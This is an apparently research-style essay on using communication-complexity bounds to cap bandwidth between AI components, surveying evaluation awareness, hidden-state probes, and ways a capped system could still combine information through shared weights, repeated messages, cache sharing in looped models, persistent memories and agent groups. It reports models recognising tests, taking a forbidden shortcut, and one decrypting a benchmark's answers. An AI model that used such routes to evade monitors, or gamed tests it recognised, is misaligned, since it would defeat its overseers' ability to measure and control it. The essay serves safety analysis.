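A model can often work out its situation with one bit per component. Suppose tests and real conversations are equally common, and each of 100 components has a weak clue that points to the right answer 60% of the time. Each component sends its best guess, and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote is right about 98% of the time with all 100 components, 85% if the cap allows only 25 to vote, and 73% if it allows only ten. Tightening the cap makes the inference gradually less reliable, with no threshold at which it becomes impossible.

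The vote also works if tests are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, the receiver should answer "test" only when at least 59 of the 100 components vote for it. It then correctly labels about 62% of tests and wrongly labels roughly one real conversation in 10,000 as a test.

Engineers call this problem decentralised detection. In the standard version, many sensors each send a short message to a fusion centre, which decides what they have observed. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, proved that when there are two possible explanations, giving identical, independent sensors the same rule for choosing their messages is as good as any mixture of rules as the number of sensors grows. With M explanations, M(M − 1)/2 groups of sensors are enough, each with its own rule, so three groups could distinguish testing, training and real use.

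One-bit messages lose some accuracy. Suppose each component's clue is a number with normally distributed noise, and the component reports only its sign. In the example with 100 components, sending the full numbers would reduce the error rate from 2.2% to 0.6%. About 160 components sending one bit each would also reach 0.6%. *Hardware Complexity of Binary Distributed Detection Systems with Isolated Local Bayesian Detectors* (1991) found that, when such signals are strong, doubling the number of sensors at least makes up for having them send only their decisions instead of pooling all their data.

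The loss is much greater if the components form a chain and each passes one bit to the next. *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* (2016) cites a proof that the error rate of such a chain cannot fall exponentially as the chain gets longer. The message "test" is the same whether one earlier clue or fifty support it, so the component that receives it has no way to work out how much weight to give its own clue. Seven bits per message solve the problem for 100 components, because they can carry a running count of the votes.

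A tree avoids most of the loss even with one-bit messages. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win, 2008) shows that the chance of missing a signal falls exponentially with the number of nodes in a tree of limited height. Under certain conditions, the nodes that combine other nodes' messages can send one bit each and still come close to the best possible rate of decline. Extra rounds also help less than they do in pointer chasing. *The Value of Feedback in Decentralized Detection* (2011) shows that letting sensors see earlier messages before they send their own does not improve the best rate in several designs.

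A transformer can take such a vote with a single attention head. If each token's value is 1 for "test" and −1 for "real" and all tokens have equal weight, the head's output is positive when most of the values are 1. Clues in a real text are rarely independent, because one author's habits may affect every paragraph. If all 100 clues reflect the same habit, they provide no more information than one clue. This dependence limits how much the system can learn from the clues, but it doesn't make them harder to combine.

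### Clues that exist only in combination

Now suppose two components each have a list of 10,000 account numbers from supposedly unrelated companies. Whoever built the simulation accidentally used one number in both lists. Each list looks ordinary on its own, so neither component has any evidence to vote on.

To find the mistake, the components have to solve set disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets overlap. Solving it without ever erring takes at least 10,000 bits in the worst case, 100 times as many as the vote. If the components can exchange only 100 tokens of 18 bits, or 1,800 bits, no setting of their weights lets them find every such overlap without error, which is the kind of guarantee the proposal needs.

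However, this result depends on the details of the example. If the lists had 1,000 numbers in common, one component could send 50 of its numbers at random, and the other would find at least one of them in its own list 99.5% of the time. At 30 bits per number, that takes 1,500 bits. The bound also does not rule out success when the cap is one full hidden state of Gemma 3 1B, which is 18,432 bits, because the bound is only 10,000 bits.

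Finding a difference can take much less communication than finding a coincidence. Suppose two components each have a copy of a log with 10,000 entries in the same order, and the copies should be identical. Checking whether any entry differs is the equality problem, which takes only 21 bits if the components share random numbers and a tiny risk of error is acceptable. If the giveaway is a contradiction between two particular dates, one component can send its date in 16 bits, which is enough for any day in a 179-year period.

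The bound also requires the two lists to be in different components with a capped channel between them. If one transformer reads both lists, one attention layer can find the match and the next can pass the result to the last token. A long text therefore doesn't make this inference difficult the way a narrow channel between two models would.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked models directly, all of them could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. Models mention being tested less often when they aren't asked, but they do so more than they used to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked how often this happened during part of the training of o3, an earlier reasoning model.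 The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage trained only capabilities.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for any reasoning about graders or overseers outside the task, whether or not the model mentioned a test. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. In one test, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and the released model. They could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

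For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with simulated tool responses. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. In tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

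Evaluation awareness has continued to rise. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

Anthropic also looks for signs that its models are aware of being tested but don't say so. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a rate of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

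peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such change. The test tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. It may seem to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation has little effect, but peralice's line also hints at what the evaluation measures.

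Recognising a test can also help a model cheat on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the test's answers.

### Looking for the conclusion in the hidden state

If a model has already worked out that it is in a test, its hidden state may contain that conclusion in a simple form. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a single number, such as a high one for real use and a low one for a test. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) credits an earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, with the first evidence that such probes can reliably distinguish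 tests from real use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probes' weights came from the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of prompt. They then tested whether the probes could separate real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model (guessing gives 0.5).

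In at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the MASK questions, a judge found no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers would show this awareness. But models mentioned evaluation more often when Heidari and colleagues shifted the hidden state towards the "evaluator" side, so the direction can influence what a model writes.

A probe may also respond to the style of a test instead of its purpose. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, first asked 37 open models to classify transcripts. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts whose format (benchmark or casual) varied independently of their purpose (test or real). The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, because it treated almost everything in a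 benchmark format as a test, even when the purpose was real.

However, Nayan and colleagues also found that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that made the models' own answers worse than chance. This part of the study focused on Gemma 3 1B and 4B, so even small models may hold information about a test that they do not use when asked.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found a weaker signal in a model designed for studying evaluation awareness that is not put into words. The paper tested how well ten probes predicted when the model would output a special marker. The best probe, applied just before the model began reasoning, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Probes built from contrasting prompts, like those of Heidari and colleagues, scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

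These results suggest that a single number can often carry some of a model's information about whether it is in a test. At 16 bits, that number would fit into one of Gemma's written tokens. But a probe shows only that the information is present at some layer, not how many bits had to move between tokens to produce it. No study cited here measures that.

### Which clues do models use?

We can therefore only infer how much bandwidth real clues need. Most of the clues that researchers have identified seem to need little. peralice's added line is in one place, so the component that reads it can send the conclusion in one bit. A benchmark format is visible in almost any part of a prompt. A tidy set of files, an unusually convenient password and a task with an obvious temptation would each make it somewhat more likely that the situation is a test, and components could combine that evidence by voting.

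Errors in a simulation are harder to classify. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. Noticing an implausible tool response may not require a comparison. Noticing that a file differs from an earlier copy does, but the comparison takes few bits if the components already store which files should match. Only finding an unexpected link between two large sets of facts, such as the repeated account number, would clearly take many bits. None of the evidence shows models relying on such links, though few researchers may have looked for them.

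Test designers could try to remove the clues that take little bandwidth to use, leaving only those that take a lot. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks came close to this, because they began with real conversations. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Even so, Astra showed evaluation awareness in nearly a tenth of the tasks.

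To prove a limit on a system's ability to work out its situation, a developer would have to show that no component sees a decisive clue, that the weaker clues do not add up to a reliable answer, and that combining any remaining evidence takes more bits than the cap allows. Communication complexity can establish only the last of these. The first two are claims about every text the system might read, in tests and in real use, and a proof that covers all possible weights does not establish them.

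## How a capped system could still reach the result

A developer might prove that two components must exchange 10,000 bits to combine certain facts, and then limit every message between them to 18 bits. The system could still get the result if the components already store most of the facts, if an occasional wrong answer doesn't matter, if the components exchange more messages than the proof assumed, or if information moves along a path that nobody counted. The first premise of the argument for a cap rules out uncounted paths, and the fourth rules out the other three possibilities.

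### Stored knowledge

A lower bound that holds for all weights also holds for weights that store useful facts, because the method Alice and Bob agree on in advance can include any library of plans or codes. Stored knowledge can't violate the bound, but it can make the bound irrelevant, since the bound allows for arbitrary inputs and real inputs often resemble what both components saw in training.

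Suppose two components have the same numbered list of a million plans, each 1,000 tokens long. At 18 bits per token, sending a plan in full takes 18,000 bits, but sending its number takes only 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Those 20 bits fit in two tokens. Two copies of one model share such a list automatically because they have the same weights, and different models trained on the same text share much of one.

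The list helps only if it contains a plan that suits the situation. A list of a million plans covers about one in a trillion of the 2⁶⁰ possible plans in the earlier 20-step example. If only one plan works, the list almost certainly lacks it. But if one plan in 100,000 works, a random list of a million contains about ten working plans, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 22,000.

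Lower bounds for transformers rarely cover tasks with many right answers. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* explains that these bounds limit the bits each player receives in proportion to the length of its input. A task with many valid answers only makes sense if a player's answer is about as long as its input, so the limit lets a player receive enough bits to produce a valid answer. The paper therefore uses a task with a single one-bit answer, which is unlike most planning.

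The components can't choose the right plan from a stored list alone if the choice depends on facts split between them. In the intruder and database example, naming a usable account takes only ten bits, but finding out whether one exists takes at least 1,000 in the worst case. Stored statistics can also reduce the number of bits needed. Suppose the same ten accounts include a usable one in 90% of companies, and both components have those ten stored. Alice sends ten bits to show which of them the intruder can get into, and Bob sends four more to name one that opens the database. With these 14 bits, they find a usable account in 90% of companies.

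Shared weights also shorten messages that aren't on a list. Both components can run the same model to predict the next token, so the sender needs few bits for a token to which the model gave a high probability. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one quarter, each token takes about two bits instead of 18, and a 1,000-token message takes about 2,000 bits.

Theorists have a measure that subtracts what the receiver already knows. Sawettamalya defines a protocol's information cost as

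I(M : X | Y, R) + I(M : Y | X, R)

Here X and Y are Alice's and Bob's inputs, R is their shared random numbers, and M is everything they send. The first term is the number of bits Bob learns about Alice's input beyond what he could work out from his own, and the second is the number Alice learns about Bob's input in the same way. If Alice sends a 1,000-bit file that Bob already has, the communication is 1,000 bits and the information cost is zero. If Bob's copy is missing ten random bits, the information cost is ten bits.

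Each bit sent reveals at most one bit of information, so a lower bound on information cost is also a lower bound on communication. A developer could account for shared knowledge by proving a lower bound on information cost for realistic inputs. But the proof would require knowing how well a trained component can predict those inputs, which depends on the weights and the training data.

The problem disappears for facts that someone generates at random after training. Suppose one component holds a new 256-bit key and can send another component 20 bits in total. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026) describes an argument that applies here. The receiver could guess the 20 bits instead of receiving them, and the guess would be right one time in 2²⁰. Without any message, the receiver can name the key with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the message can raise that probability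 by a factor of at most 2²⁰, to 2⁻²³⁶. No stored knowledge can improve on this. The guarantee doesn't limit what a component can do with facts that were predictable all along.

### Tolerated errors

A model that succeeds on 90% of ordinary cases may be dangerous even if a theorem proves that it fails on some input. The main bounds differ in how much they guarantee when the model is allowed some errors.

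| Task | Source | What the bound still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two strings | Rao and Yehudayoff | Almost nothing: 21 bits are enough for a one-in-a-million error rate |
| Looking up a list entry after a one-way message | *Data Streams* | At least one error in eight on random lists, if the list has 300 bits or more and the message is a tenth as long |
| Checking two large sets for an overlap | *Data Streams* | A fixed fraction of n bits, for certain distributions of sets |
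| Pointer chasing with one round too few | Mao and colleagues | On the order of n/k + k bits on random tables, even with one error in three |
| Function composition in one attention layer | Peng and colleagues | A minimum error rate on random lists |
| Function composition in a state-space model | Zubić and colleagues | At least one error in three on some distribution of inputs |
| Function composition in a decoder with several layers | *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* | Only that the model fails on some input |

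Chakrabarti and colleagues' proof of their bound on numerical precision relies on exact string comparison, so it doesn't apply if the layer is allowed to make rare errors. The theorem about multi-layer decoders covers only deterministic protocols.

The one-layer bound for function composition is more useful because it has no unspecified constants. The minimum error rate in the theorem can never exceed a third, but Peng and colleagues derive it from a stronger inequality:

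h(δ) + δ log₂ n ≥ R/n

Here δ is the error rate, n is the number of people on each list, R is the number of bits by which the message is too short, and h(δ) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given answer is wrong. For the 32-head layer and lists of 10,000 people, the inequality raises the minimum error rate from 16.8% to about 43%. Any layer whose message is shorter than about 114,900 bits, 86% of what the full list requires, must be wrong more than 10% of the time.

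That average-case guarantee holds at a realistic size, but it assumes random entries and questions spread evenly over the list. If 90% of questions concern the same 500 people, a message of about 6,600 bits containing only those 500 entries is enough for 90% accuracy. A developer would have to know which questions matter before relying on the larger figure.

### Tasks with many parts

Errors matter more when a task has many parts that must all be right. A system that gets each of 100 independent parts right 90% of the time gets all of them right about once in 38,000 attempts. Direct-product theorems show that components cannot avoid this kind of decline in the success rate by encoding many parts together.

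For example, suppose Bob has to learn 1,000 random 20-bit numbers from Alice. If she can send only 18 bits for a single number, he can get it right at most a quarter of the time. If she can send 18,000 bits for all 1,000, then by the guessing argument he can get every number right with a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. But Alice can use the same 18,000 bits to send 900 of the numbers in full, so Bob gets 90% of them right every time. The theorem therefore protects against a danger only if that danger requires all the numbers to be right.

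For yes-or-no questions, the guessing argument works only if the parties exchange less than one bit per question, because a blind guess is already right half the time. Suruga removed this restriction in November 2026 with a theorem whose main result came from ChatGPT. It applies to any fixed task with finitely many inputs, any distribution of inputs and any number of rounds. The threshold is the task's zero-error information complexity, which is the least information that two parties' messages must reveal for them to solve one instance without ever being wrong. If the parties exchange fewer bits per instance than this, their chance of solving all the instances falls exponentially as the number of instances grows, whereas with slightly more bits it approaches certainty.

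In the long run, then, tolerating errors doesn't reduce the number of bits this kind of task needs per instance. A system that may fail 99% of the time needs as many as one that may fail 1% of the time. This holds when the limit is a hard maximum, as a cap would be. If the limit applied only to the average number of bits, a system could halve that average by giving up half the time.

Earlier theorems covered less. Some general ones guaranteed that the success rate falls exponentially with the number of instances, n, only if total communication was below roughly √n times what one instance needs, or 100 times for 10,000 instances. *A Strong Direct Product Theorem for Disjointness* (Klauck, 2009) proved the full result for set disjointness. *A direct product theorem for bounded-round public-coin randomized communication complexity* (Jain, Pereszlényi and Yao, 2012) covered every task when the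 design fixes the number of messages, including pointer chasing with one message too few. Its guarantee weakens as the number of messages, t, grows, because the exponent is proportional to n/t². If the unspecified constant were 1, then 1,000 instances and ten messages would give a success rate of at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

These theorems help a safety case if a harmful act needs many independent computations that must all be correct, with no chance to notice and repair a mistake. But many harmful acts need only one successful attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, attempts are independent, and failures have no consequences, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 99.5%.

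Sawettamalya proves a bound that covers both situations. To decide whether at least d of n instances have the answer "yes", the parties must communicate at least on the order of min(d, n + 1 − d) × (I − c) bits, where I is the information cost of one instance and c is a constant. The first factor is about 500 for a majority of 1,000 instances. For "at least one" it is 1, so the theorem guarantees no more communication than a single instance would need, although some tasks of this kind, such as set disjointness, are known to need far more.

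### More messages

A cap on the bits sent at each step does not limit the total, which can grow with the number of steps. Even at one bit per step, a million steps can carry a million bits. At 18 bits per token, a million tokens can carry 18 million. In pointer chasing, Alice could send Bob her whole table of about a million entries in about 1.2 million tokens.

A guarantee therefore needs a limit on the total communication between components. If finding an overlap between two lists takes 10,000 bits, the components may exchange at most 555 tokens, which carry 9,990 bits. This limit has to apply for as long as either component remembers what it has received. If it applies only to each conversation and memory lasts from one conversation to the next, the components can exchange enough bits to find the overlap in two conversations. A developer could erase each component's memory between conversations,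 but would also have to account for any files or tool results that both can read later.

The timing of messages can also carry information. A component that may send a one-bit message at any of 1,000 steps conveys about ten extra bits by its choice of step. The standard model excludes this. In Suruga's version, the shared history determines who sends each bit, so silence conveys nothing. A real system can match the model if every component sends a fixed-length message at fixed times, even when it has no new information to send.

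A capped system can also reach the result if it can write while it is still reading. Zubić and colleagues show that their bound for state-space models still holds if the model writes out reasoning after it has read all the lookup tables. If it can write one extra token after each token it reads, the bound no longer applies, and a single layer can compose any number of tables. The model stores the entry it is looking for and, when that entry appears, copies the result as the next entry to look for. With a million entries per table, this takes four 20-bit numbers, or 80 bits.

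The construction uses lists of numbers as tokens, so a model restricted to ordinary vocabulary might not be able to copy it directly. But agents often write between tool results, so a proof about a model that reads everything before it writes may not apply to them. For models that write while they read, the relevant limit is total memory. Zubić and colleagues prove that such a model is equivalent to a program that reads its input once with about L × d × p bits of memory, where d is the size of each layer's state. A developer can still use that figure to prove limits on recall, as in the example of the 48-layer model and the list of random tokens.

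### Cache sharing in looped models

In an ordinary transformer, a token can use earlier tokens' results only from lower layers, so hidden chains of computation stay short. Some ways of saving memory in a looped model can remove this limit.

*LoopCoder-v2*, a 2026 paper on looped models for programming, explains why developers want to save memory. A standard cache stores separate keys and values for every layer in every loop, so its size grows in proportion to the number of loops. With too many loops, the cache makes many designs impractical on devices with little memory.

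Huginn is the experimental looped model with two layers at the start, two at the end and four in the middle that repeat as a group. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues gave its loops k cache slots in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Loop i reads and writes slot i mod k, the remainder after dividing i by k. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. The model had not trained with shared slots, but with four of them it scored 5.86 on a test of conversation, compared with 5.63 for the standard version.

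LatentMathBench pointed out in September 2026 that this scheme opens a path from late loops back to early ones. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. When it finishes a token, the slot that loop 1 uses contains the result of loop 6. At the next token, loop 1 reads that result, and loop 6 builds on it and stores a new one. Each token can therefore extend the hidden chain by five loops. The chain can grow with the length of the text even though no token gets more than ten loops, and the written tokens could be meaningless filler.

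For Huginn with 32 loops and four cache slots, loop 1 reads what loop 29 stored at the previous token. A chain of computation that follows this path gains 28 loops of four layers, or 112 layers, at every token. After 1,000 tokens it could pass through about 112,000 layers, compared with 132 if each loop had its own cache. The path is also wide, because the values that one layer stores for one token fill 84,480 bits. The token itself carries 16 bits, since Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 entries.

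Geiping and colleagues describe two more shortcuts with similar effects. If a model can stop looping early on easy tokens, some cache entries are missing, so later tokens read the deepest entry available. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) gives the lookup rule, in which each layer uses the most recent entry from the same position in the four-layer group. The other shortcut is latent feedback, which the model can do without extra training. It starts a token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, which saves one or two loops per token.

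The design contains these paths, but a trained model may not use them for long computations. Huginn was trained without them, so nothing in its training rewarded using them. When a model processes a prompt in parallel, all the tokens go through each loop together, so an early loop cannot use results from a later one. The long chain therefore forms only where the model processes tokens one after another. OpenAI has not said how GPT-6 Astra stores its cache, or whether its statement about depth refers to one token or a whole text.

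The fix is to forbid any loop from reading results that a later loop produced. Giving each loop its own cache does this but uses more memory. Huginn with 32 loops would store 132 sets of keys and values per token, compared with 20 when its loops share four slots. Every loop could also read only what the first loop stored, which needs eight sets but might make the model less accurate. Either way, a developer can check that the model's code follows the rule before training.

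### Opaque memories and weight updates

A cache normally disappears at the end of a conversation. Redwood Research considers models that would store some of their activations and read them back in later conversations. Redwood finds this loop less worrying than hidden-state reasoning within one conversation because it is slow. It also discusses a version of its depth measure that would exclude loops taking a day or a week per step. A bandwidth count has to include them, because one stored hidden state per day carries 18,432 bits, more than the 10,000 needed to find an overlap between the two lists, and a year of daily states carries 6.7 million.

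Some models also change their own weights while they work, which researchers call test-time training. Redwood Research counts these changes towards depth by default, because a system could in principle write its last layer's activations into weights that its first layer uses at the next token. It is more concerned about versions in which an outer training process adjusts the model to make its updates more useful later, because this directly rewards the model for storing information in its weights. The simplest form, in which the model only trains to predict the text it is reading, concerns Redwood less.

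The nominal widths of these paths in a model like Gemma 3 1B show how much a count of written tokens can miss.

| Path | Bits per use | Equivalent number of written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One written token | 18 | 1 |
| One hidden state | 18,432 | 1,024 |
| Cache entries for one token in all layers | 212,992 | about 11,800 |
| One update to all the weights | about 16 billion | about 890 million |

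The last figure greatly overstates what a single update can reveal. If the update depends only on a private text of 1,000 tokens, it can carry at most 18,000 bits about that text. A developer can therefore calculate a path's limit from its narrowest point, including its source, instead of its nominal width. But the path still isn't safe to ignore, because 18,000 bits could reveal the entire private text.

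Redwood Research does not count ordinary training between uses towards depth, since it treats that training as a separate process outside the AI system. But training matters for a bandwidth cap if one component's private conversations become training data for another, because the facts in them then cross the cut between them. A developer can prevent this by freezing the weights during use and keeping each component's private text out of the others' training data.

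### Rules for counting bits

Redwood Research's bits-only alternative counts a break in the hidden chain wherever a model outputs only a few bits, even if those bits encode invented tokens. Redwood defends this definition by suggesting that reasoning in hidden states may become useful at a smaller training scale than reasoning in invented tokens, so the definition might still cover the designs companies are most likely to build.

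Caching makes such a definition hard to state, because one pass could store thousands of bits and later passes could copy them out a few at a time. Banning caches is not an option, because every practical language model uses one.

Redwood Research proposes two possible rules. One limits the total bits that pass through the narrow points to a fixed fraction of the total arithmetic operations. The other limits the operations used for any single token to a fixed multiple of the average, not counting the initial processing of the prompt.

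Gemma 3 1B performs roughly two billion operations per token, or 110 million for each bit it outputs. Suppose one ordinary pass stores 18,000 bits and the next 999 passes copy them out with almost no computation. The system then outputs one bit for every 110,000 operations, so the first rule can exclude it. Now suppose the first pass performs two trillion operations, as many as 1,000 ordinary passes. The system is back to 110 million operations per bit, so the first rule allows it. But that pass uses 1,000 times the average number of operations per token, so the second rule can exclude it.

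Both rules have problems. The fraction must be generous enough to allow the smallest of the large models, which perform fewer operations per bit of output. Redwood Research expects that some uses, such as controlling robots in real time, may need very uneven amounts of computation and a high ratio of output to computation, and suggests handling them case by case. Both rules also count useless operations, so a system could satisfy them by doing pointless arithmetic. That would waste the computation that the cache saves, so developers would have little commercial reason to do it.

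Ratios of this kind are not enough for a proof based on communication complexity, because the theory gives Alice and Bob unlimited computation. For such a proof, we have to count the cache as a message from earlier passes to later ones. In the example, that message has 18,000 bits, so a lower bound above 18,000 bits would still apply. In an ordinary transformer, however, the cache holds enough to reconstruct all the earlier text, so counting it leaves no useful cap between one part of a text and the next. A cap works better between separate models that do not share a cache.

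### Groups of agents

The number of links in a group grows roughly as the square of the number of agents. If 100 agents can each send an 18-bit token to every other agent in each round, there are 9,900 links. A cut that divides the group into two equal halves severs 5,000 of them, so 90,000 bits can cross it per round, or about 92 million if the agents send hidden states instead of tokens. To use a lower bound, a developer must therefore cap the total across every relevant cut, for example by routing all messages between the halves through one narrow channel.

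Redwood Research proposes a separate measure for such groups, the maximum number of arithmetic operations in an opaque system, meaning one or more models that interact without going through readable tokens. An ordinary model and one that reasons in hidden states get similar totals, because a forward pass over a long text already involves a lot of computation that people can't read. The total for Gemma 3 1B with 32,768 tokens is at least 66 trillion operations. If 1,000 copies exchange text, each counts as a separate system with that total, but if they exchange hidden states, they count as a single system with at least 66 quadrillion operations.

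The measure reflects how much hidden computation a group of models can do, but not how many bits they exchange or which tasks they can solve. It also rises in proportion to the computation each model uses, so it grows much faster than depth as developers build larger models. Redwood Research therefore sees it mainly as a way to detect large jumps, and recommends that developers who build models with long hidden chains at least avoid letting groups of them communicate in hidden states. Building the first such model may take a lot of research and engineering, but connecting many of them afterwards may be very easy.

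## What a cap would cost, and whether it would be kept

A cap that closed all of these paths would also hinder ordinary work, because the theorems depend on which component holds which facts, not on what the facts mean. Suppose page 3 of a contract refers to Schedule B, on page 90, for the interest rate on late payments. Finding the rate is function composition, just like finding the profession of John's mother. A programmer who follows a call from one file to a function in another, and then to a setting in a third, is chasing pointers.

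### Useful and harmful tasks with the same form

In the database example, Alice and Bob need at least 1,000 bits in the worst case to be certain whether any of 1,000 accounts is both within an intruder's reach and able to open the database. A law firm has the same problem when it checks whether any of 1,000 companies is both a client of one office and an opponent of another. If two components can always do the firm's check under a given cap, they can also check whether an intruder has a route to the database under that cap, by treating each account as a company.

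The cap may even harm the useful task more than the dangerous one, because the firm has to be sure that no conflict exists, while the intruder needs only one working account. If one in ten of the accounts within the intruder's reach also opens the database, Alice can pick ten of the reachable accounts at random and name them in 100 bits, and the chance that at least one works is about 65%.

A cap can block harmful work without blocking useful work only if the harmful work needs more communication. To write code, an agent might need 200 bits from the component that stores the map of the company's network, such as the address of a test server, while planning an intrusion might take thousands. A 500-bit limit would then allow the coding and hinder the intrusion. But the developer would have to know that all the jobs customers want fit under the limit, and much of the protection would come from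 keeping the map away from the coding agent.

### Models with narrower links

Some experimental networks deliberately narrow the links between modules, for example by having them share a small workspace or send each other symbols from a fixed codebook. Commercial developers also narrow some links, mainly to save memory and time, and their results show how much moderate narrowing reduces a large model's performance.

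DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, compresses its attention cache. It turns each token's hidden state into a much shorter list of numbers, stores only that list, and expands it into keys and values when the attention heads use them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache at 70 KB per token, compared with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this kind of attention performs about as well as standard attention.

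The compressed cache still holds 9,216 bits per token in each of the model's 61 layers, 512 times as many as an 18-bit token. Compression also doesn't shrink the message in the one-layer theorems, which stays at H(d + 1)p because each head still takes its own weighted average of the expanded values.

DeepSeek also halved the traffic to its experts, the parts of the model that each process only some of the tokens, by sending them hidden states with 8 bits per number instead of 16. The experts' outputs still use 16 bits to preserve accuracy. In tests on models with about seven billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that a 10-bit format worked about as well as 16 bits for these outputs. They did not adopt it because converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% overhead.

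These results support the fifth premise for modest caps. But savings of two to seven times are a poor guide to how well Gemma 3 1B would work if a hidden state were narrowed to a single token, which would cut it by a factor of 1,024. The premise is more plausible for a cap between separate models that exchange text, because they already work with narrow links.

### The US limit on chip bandwidth

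The US government has tried a bandwidth cap on hardware. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to limit military uses of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put a chip in a new restricted category only if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory chips, and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. A chip with a much higher score could stay outside the category if its bandwidth was below the threshold.

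Nvidia, the US chip designer, developed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily. Zhao and colleagues report that the H800's links to other chips in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900.

DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 H800s and designed both the model and the training around their slower links. Its engineers avoided splitting a single layer's arithmetic across several chips, because the chips would have had to exchange data constantly. They scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was on its way. They also divided the 256 experts among eight machines and let each token use experts on at most four of them, so each token crossed the network between machines at most four times instead of eight.

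This required up to 20 of the processing units on each chip to handle communication instead of calculation during training. Even so, the full training took only 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, the resulting model was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time.

The US had abandoned the bandwidth threshold by the time DeepSeek published these results. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change on 17 October 2023 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) and put it into effect a month later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the bureau believed chips designed to stay under the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones.

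The new rule covers data-centre chips with a processing score of at least 4,800, whatever their bandwidth. It also covers those with a score of at least 1,600 if the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. This second test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For the same reason, the rule adds up the scores of all the chips on a circuit board. A bandwidth cap on a group of AI agents similarly needs to count their total bandwidth.

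### Training with less communication

Researchers have also found ways to train models with far less communication. In ordinary training across several groups of machines, the groups exchange updates after every step. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each group instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, the model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication between groups.

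*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reproduced this result with a 150-million-parameter model. The model reached a perplexity of 13.73 with one exchange every 500 steps and 13.68 with an exchange at every step (lower perplexity means better text prediction). A single group training alone reached 16.17.

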